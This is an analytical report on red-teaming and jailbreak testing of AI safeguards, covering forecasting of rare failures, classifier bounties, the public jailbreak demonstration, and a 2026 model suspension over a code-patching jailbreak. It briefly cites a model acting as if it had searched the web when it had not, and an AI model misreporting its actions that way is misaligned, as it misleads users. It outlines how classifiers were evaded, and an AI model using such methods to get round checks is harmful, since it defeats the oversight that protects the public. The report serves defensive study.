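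The method also helped to plan red-teaming. When the researchers used it to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks on a fixed budget, the forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. The gain was small, but accuracy rose to 79 per cent when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

Angell and colleagues have since found a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities without relying on one prewritten sentence. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could measure a probability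 of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

Their measurements also show how much wording matters. When they had another model reword a harmful question without trying to make it more effective, the chance that Phi-4 would answer it rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Forecasts based on some of the reworded questions matched the results for the rest well. But this was a fairly easy test, because they split the questions at random, so most of the "unseen" ones closely resembled questions already measured.

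### Replaying real conversations

Invented prompts may differ from what people send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used these grades to predict how the new model would behave after release, then compared the predictions with what it did in real use.

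The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

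Replaying conversations is a good way to estimate fairly common misbehaviour among ordinary users, but it is much weaker for rare attacks. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5 per cent. The replayed messages were also written to an older model, so they cannot include attacks that people developed by probing the new one.

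### Attacks that are missing from the sample

Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their simulated deployment from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, but did not study this.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the forecast can fail even without an adaptive attacker. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a rare type that usually makes a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, so the line through its highest scores would describe only the other types. Ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100 of the rare type.

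One test of Jones and colleagues' method used real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was about threefold. But this training requires a large collection of prompts that already includes the rare type, so it cannot prepare the model for a technique that nobody has invented yet.

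Suppose a company tests 100,000 prompts of every type it knows and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 33,000, or 3,000 failures in 100 million hostile requests. After release, someone invents a different type of attack that works half the time and posts it on a forum. If only 1 per cent of the hostile requests use it, they cause 500,000 failures. The calculated limit was correct only for the types of prompt in the test.

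Testing a million similar prompts would not have helped, because none would have been of the new type. The company needed testers who would try things its own staff had not thought of, and public bounties are one way to find them.

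## Constitutional Classifiers: paid testers, then the public

Anthropic first paid selected red-teamers to attack Constitutional Classifiers, a set of safety classifiers, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it let anyone attack a related version, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week. Few cases come so close to a controlled comparison of paid testers and the public, although the tests differed in other ways too.

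### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules about which subjects a model may discuss. In the example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The classifiers learn from the list of permitted subjects not to block chemistry in general.

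The researchers had a helpful-only model write requests and answers on subjects from both lists. They translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. Then they added a lot of harmless text and trained two language models on all of it. If a new kind of misuse appears, the company can add a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

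One classifier reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. An attack therefore has to get past both classifiers and the model's training to refuse. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, about 14 per cent succeeded against the model alone, 2 per cent with the request classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

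### The closed test

Anthropic ran the test as a bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them were active over two months. They included academics, experienced contractors and newcomers. Anthropic told them how the system was built and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in all.

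Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with the participants' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high.

To grade an answer, the researchers listed the details that a helpful-only model usually gives for that question, and had a language model check how many the answer included. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions, and none of the 113 reports did. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

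Many of the passing answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful red-teamers often asked a milder question than the forbidden one, or got the model to write so much that its answer included some of the expected details.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. The results for individual questions support him. Four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the participants together had passing answers to all ten. No individual had all ten, because each person was working for their own bounty, but a group that pooled its task-specific jailbreaks, as the 4chan users pooled their wordings, would have had them.

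Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success helps an attacker much less than it might seem, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. They offer the calculation only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it fits a lone attacker much better than one who can get the missing answers from other people.

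The system in the closed test was also impractical to deploy, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site. To reduce refusals, the researchers expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The new version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it stopped more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone, but no human red team had yet attacked it.

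### A week in public

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out those who gave up before that.

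Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's method was borderline because it needed parts of the answer fed in on the last question and substantial changes on some others. The other two passed with methods that Anthropic did not count as universal.

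A bug in the demonstration's web page let people move up a level without jailbreaking anything, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. The grader, a language model, refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed 0.26 per cent of the outcomes.

### What differed besides the crowd

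| | Closed test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | one week |
| Participants | 183 active, chosen from applicants | 339, open to anyone |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | ten, on four kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | automatic grading throughout |
| Prizes | up to $15,000 a report from the start | none for the first two days, then $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed |
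| Harmless traffic | 44% of all traffic refused | probably the updated version, with few extra refusals |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline |

The crowd's size is a poor explanation for its success, since it had less than twice as many people as the closed test and they probably spent fewer hours in total. The demonstration was also easier, with fewer questions, faster feedback and, in all likelihood, much less strict classifiers. The closed test's classifiers blocked nearly half of all requests, which made them hard to get past.

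Luck could also account for the difference. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break and a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average. The formula for search times in the previous section then gives a 28 per cent chance that testers would find no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours.

The public demonstration also involved little coordination. The prizes went to whoever succeeded first, so participants had a reason to keep their methods to themselves. A forum whose members shared all their methods might have succeeded in less than six days.

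Anthropic points out that real attackers would face two further difficulties. They would have no grader, so someone trying to make a weapon could check the instructions only by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weaknesses it found. However, real attackers would have more than a week to try.

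### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that further attacks exposed in the original design. One classifier checked only the user's input, and the other checked only the model's output. Some attackers got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through a long harmless text. Others had the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the request.

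The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This made the safeguards about 50 per cent more expensive to run, so they next put a cheaper classifier in front to screen everything and pass on only what looked suspicious. In the final version, the first stage is a probe like the one on Fable 5, which costs almost nothing because the guarded model has already done most of the computing. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

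z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is the logarithm of the estimated odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe estimates odds of 20 to 1 that it is harmful and the classifier estimates 5 to 1 that it is not, the combined odds are about 2.5 to 1 that it is harmful. The two perform better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each system in a bounty with eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got passing answers to more than five.

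| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teamers' requests | Rate per million requests | Running cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

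The savings are large, and a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent removes the main objection to the 2025 prototype. The gains in robustness are less certain. If the final version were no better than the two-stage system, a test of 198,000 requests would have a 48 per cent chance of finding at most one vulnerability. If it were only as good as the original design, the chance would be 12 per cent. Both figures treat requests as independent, which makes the test look more informative than it is. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 requests, less than half the original rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, although the guarded models, the bounties and some of the questions also changed.

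No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, with up to $35,000 on offer. Participants in the earlier bounty on the two-stage system had also found no jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that produces no universal jailbreak therefore appears to be weak evidence of what the best attackers can do.

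The red-teamer who found the final version's one high-risk vulnerability spent 30 hours on it. The other red-teamers worked about 1,700 hours in total and found nothing as serious. A company estimating what a crowd of users can do should use the whole group's total of more than 1,700 hours, because a crowd can put in that much time.

### Bugs that work as jailbreaks

One report in the closed 2025 test at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues then found that the classifier had worked, but a fault in the surrounding software let the system send up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after an answer was flagged. They excluded the report from their results, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the forbidden text.

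Cunningham and colleagues also ran into bugs of this kind, and concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. These bugs are another reason for red-teamers to attack the complete product, and to repeat the attacks when the software changes. An automated test that feeds prompts directly to a classifier would have missed the 128 tokens.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested systems from several companies over a longer period. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. Breaking one leading system took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more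 heavily than almost anything else.

Defences elsewhere were often much weaker. Davies (2025), who works on the institute's attacks, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. More capable models were hardly any harder to break. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, so improvements in robustness seem to come from companies' spending on safeguards.

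Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and they're hard to translate into the time an ordinary attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute's staff are specialists, and they sometimes have inside help. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and access to its safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so they could attack the rest separately. An outsider would presumably take longer. But automation replaces an expert's hours with computer time, and in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

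Later results don't show another 40-fold rise. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5 and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. The security company Penligent reported that the institute found more universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. By then, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Six hours is still an improvement if hacking requests were previously among those that took 10 minutes.

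### Whether a higher cost is enough

One could conclude from this record that safeguards always fail, and that a developer should plan as if a universal jailbreak exists. Davies comes close to this view. He expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, and says "we're a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

The institute's report argues that delay is valuable in itself. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but malicious users can't yet easily get at it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally but 32 and 49 per cent under two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied. Defenders can't rely on this effect, though,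 because the institute's own jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model.

The buffer also depends on how well competing models are safeguarded. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four models under identical conditions in July. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. An attacker will use a model that is easier to jailbreak if it can do what they need, so a company's strong safeguards mostly prevent misuse of abilities that its rivals' models lack.

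The effort of finding a jailbreak is an obstacle for someone who works alone, and most people could not do in seven hours what the institute's experts did. It matters much less for a group that shares jailbreaks. If one expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user.

Making jailbreaks harder to find helps even against such a group, if the company can fix them quickly. Suppose the group spends a total of 100 hours a day searching, and the company closes each jailbreak one day after the group finds it. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, the group will almost always have one that works. If it takes 1,700 hours, the group searches for 17 days to get one day of use, so it has a working jailbreak about 6 per cent of the time. That rises to about 84 per cent if the members keep the method quiet and the company takes three months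 to notice.

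## Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after its staff and outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted the model over a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone until 1 July. Few releases have such full public records of both the testing and the aftermath, although the government never fully explained the restriction.

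### What the safeguards had to stop

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, which is very capable at hacking without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and told it to turn them into a working attack. It succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model.

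Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Anthropic conceded at launch that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch attackers before they used one widely. The system card's more specific target was for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

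### Testing before release

Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks, such as creating ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and breaking into a target system. Earlier Claude models could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the likely reason was the safeguards and not a lack of skill.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
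| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours | two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | at least ten days | one Firefox attack and some simpler tasks, none universal |
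| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |

Both jailbreaks in the public bounty worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed its own rewording or extra software. The contestants averaged about 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations on the same idea.

The automated attacker completed 5 per cent of the tasks on Fable 5, a large improvement on 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not regard this result as a serious weakness, noting that most of the tasks were simple and some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. That seems reasonable, since a short task gives a classifier less to detect. 10a Labs, a contractor that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware, found that the classifiers detected the overall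 pattern once enough pieces had appeared.

Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. It then spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique from February 2026, without finding a universal jailbreak.

The UK institute's result was the most worrying. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

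CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, mentioned this result alongside the six hours the institute needed to break GPT-5.5. But the institute warned against such comparisons because it had a "compressed testing window" and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The result shows that skilled testers were making progress when their time ran out, but it does not establish how much longer they needed.

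### What the bounties left out

Anthropic listed several limits on the two bounties. Each limit removed a kind of pressure that the public would apply, and the other tests covered only some of those pressures.

| Limit | Missing pressure | Whether another test supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| No access through the API, the interface for programs | large numbers of automated attempts | partly, through the automated attacker |
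| No rewinding after a block | adapting to each refusal and trying again from the same point | yes, but only by a machine |
| Public contestants attacked Opus 4.8 | attacks fitted to the product on sale | yes, through the private bounty and the UK institute |
| Private contestants had to pass verification | a wide variety of attackers | only against the substitute model |
| Short duration | months of searching and new techniques | no |

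The use of Opus 4.8 as a substitute matters because Fable 5's probe reads Fable 5's own internal activity. Anthropic trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data, so an attack that fooled only Fable 5's probe would have failed in the public contest. The large, open group in the contest therefore attacked a system similar to Fable 5, while a small vetted group attacked Fable 5 itself.

The bounty's 1,000 hours of searching were also few for a popular product. If a universal jailbreak took 330 hours to find on average, a search of that length would still miss it about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is strong evidence only against jailbreaks that are easier to find than that. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". If there were 200 million users and one in a million spent an hour a day attacking it, those 200 people would match the bounty's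 hours in five days.

Anthropic did not mention sharing among its caveats, although the rewards discouraged it here as they had in the 2025 public demonstration.

### The first three days

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots and said he had used several AI agents together to get useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

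SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not disable the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. According to Anthropic, a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material.

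The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny may well have got answers that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse, without getting anything the classifiers were meant to stop. Outsiders can't settle this because they have only his screenshots and the company's account of its private data. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days", but did not discuss how serious the bypass was.

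0DIN, which pays for reports of AI jailbreaks, tested Fable 5 with jailbreaks it already knew. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the test short, so 11 is a minimum.

Before launch, an Anthropic partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful hacking requests, and none worked. Both results could be right if 0DIN's collection included unpublished jailbreaks, or ones that worked on subjects other than hacking.

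Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers then used a manual process with several steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the paper at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) explained in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in other people's software.

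### The government's order

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. Amazon's role was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

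Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give the models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

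The letter did not specify the danger, and the Commerce Department declined Bloomberg's request for comment, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Most of the known reasons come from officials who spoke anonymously. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anything at that level, he said, should go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its defences. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reported a fear of unauthorised access from China.

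Officials also criticized Anthropic's conduct. One accused it of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. FOX Business also reported that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June.

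The government had some reason for caution. When officials learn that someone has bypassed the safeguards on such a capable hacking model, they cannot quickly tell what else the method might allow. But a rule about nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American user. The rule stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic had to block all users.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export law unprecedented because Lutnick had extended technology-transfer rules to the mere use of a model. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress raised similar questions about what the order meant for other AI systems. A Commerce under secretary would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's reported role when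 a House committee later asked about it, according to S&P Global.

### Whether the bypass was minor

Anthropic argued in its defence that Amazon's method had produced nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases by leading developers would stop.

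Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found.

Moussouris went further in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, arguing that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

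About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at it. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the signatories could judge the general risk much better than the paper's finding.

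The public evidence favours Anthropic, because an attacker gains little from getting a piece of attack code out of Fable 5 if every model can write it. But the researchers used known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so the comparison cannot show whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require trying the method on code whose flaws weaker models had missed, and Anthropic has not published such a test.

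FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's paper supports this. Axios reported only that the other companies had called officials, and Anthropic understood that the government had received a single jailbreak.

### Why a single team's report mattered so much

The report that led to the suspension came from one research team at a large company. The method, which thousands of hours of red-teaming had missed, did not require many people or much skill.

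The testers may have seen the behaviour that Amazon found. Anthropic had given them offensive tasks, such as building ransomware, so a red-teamer who got Fable 5 to patch some code would have had no grounds to claim a reward. ALICE, one of the outside testers, completed none of its assigned tasks but reported before the launch that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Amazon's finding looks like an example of that inconsistency. More testing on the same tasks would probably have made little difference, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about which behaviour counted as a failure.

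The finding could have been more serious if many users had learned the method. It was an ordinary request in plain English, so anyone who read about it on a forum could have tried it within minutes. Amazon told Anthropic about it privately, which gave Anthropic a chance to respond before the method spread.

### The return

Anthropic spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day with a retrained classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic said that when the technique did get through, the answers might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said that CAISI, the US government's testing institute, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed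 that both were extremely strong.

The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Those 100 attempts would be easy to notice if they came from one account, but harder to notice if 100 people made one each.

Moussouris was right about the drawback of the fix. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too strict. Moussouris titled her July post on the subject "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

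### Planning for jailbreaks

Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards on the assumption that some attacks would get through. The main precaution is a wide "safety margin", so the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic later explained the policy by dividing security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, attacks on power or water systems | block |
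| High-risk dual use | writing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other models can't | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | repairing known flaws, debugging, analysing malware | allow, apart from mistakes |

With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only low-risk material, and an attacker must get much further to obtain a working exploit. Anthropic regarded Amazon's method as a minor jailbreak of this kind. The margin also affects honest users, though less than outright refusals would, because in most products Opus 4.8 answers them instead.

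Anthropic also began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) noted that this overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. The company says it doesn't train models on the data, records every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

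Investigators need the stored data to study new jailbreaks and to find attacks they can recognize only by reading several requests together. The limit on how long the data is kept protects customers' privacy but also helps patient attackers. If someone spreads a task over three months, Anthropic will have deleted most of the record by the end, unless something made it suspicious early on.

After the suspension, Anthropic started a HackerOne programme for reports of hacking jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

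### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A promise to respond according to severity requires some agreement about what is severe. In June the government treated an issue that Anthropic considered minor as an emergency, and the industry had no common standard for judging severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July.

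The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on the four criteria that Anthropic later used for Fable 5.1, and adds the scores:

- Capability gain gets the top score of 4 if the jailbreak gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
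- Breadth scores 0 if the technique works on only a single vulnerability.
- Ease of weaponization scores higher the less effort and skill an attacker needs once they know the technique.
- Discoverability gets the full score if the technique is public, and 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise if, for example, the developer cannot fix the weakness soon.

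Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and gotten it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same jailbreak today would produce the same answer, but it would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the model would add no capability.

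Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0 on this scale, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Its extreme ease of use would then not affect the rating. The rule makes sense as a measure of what Fable 5 added, but Anthropic helped write it soon after a dispute in which it would have supported Anthropic's position. It also means that jailbreaks get lower severity ratings as competing models improve, even if attackers cause as much damage as before.

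A crowd can change discoverability more than any other criterion. If someone posts a secret method on a forum, its discoverability score goes from the lowest to the highest in a day without any change to the model. A rating from a confidential pre-release test can therefore become too low as soon as the method leaks.

### Claims and tests since July

Within days of Fable 5's return, there was a new claim that someone had broken it. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) cited online rumours and a thread on X by the security researcher Vitto Rivabella, but no independent confirmation.

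In September, Anthropic said in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is weaker than its June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. In the card's example, a critical jailbreak has to be easy to discover and use as well as universal. The September statement could therefore be true even if an expert had a universal jailbreak that took months to develop.

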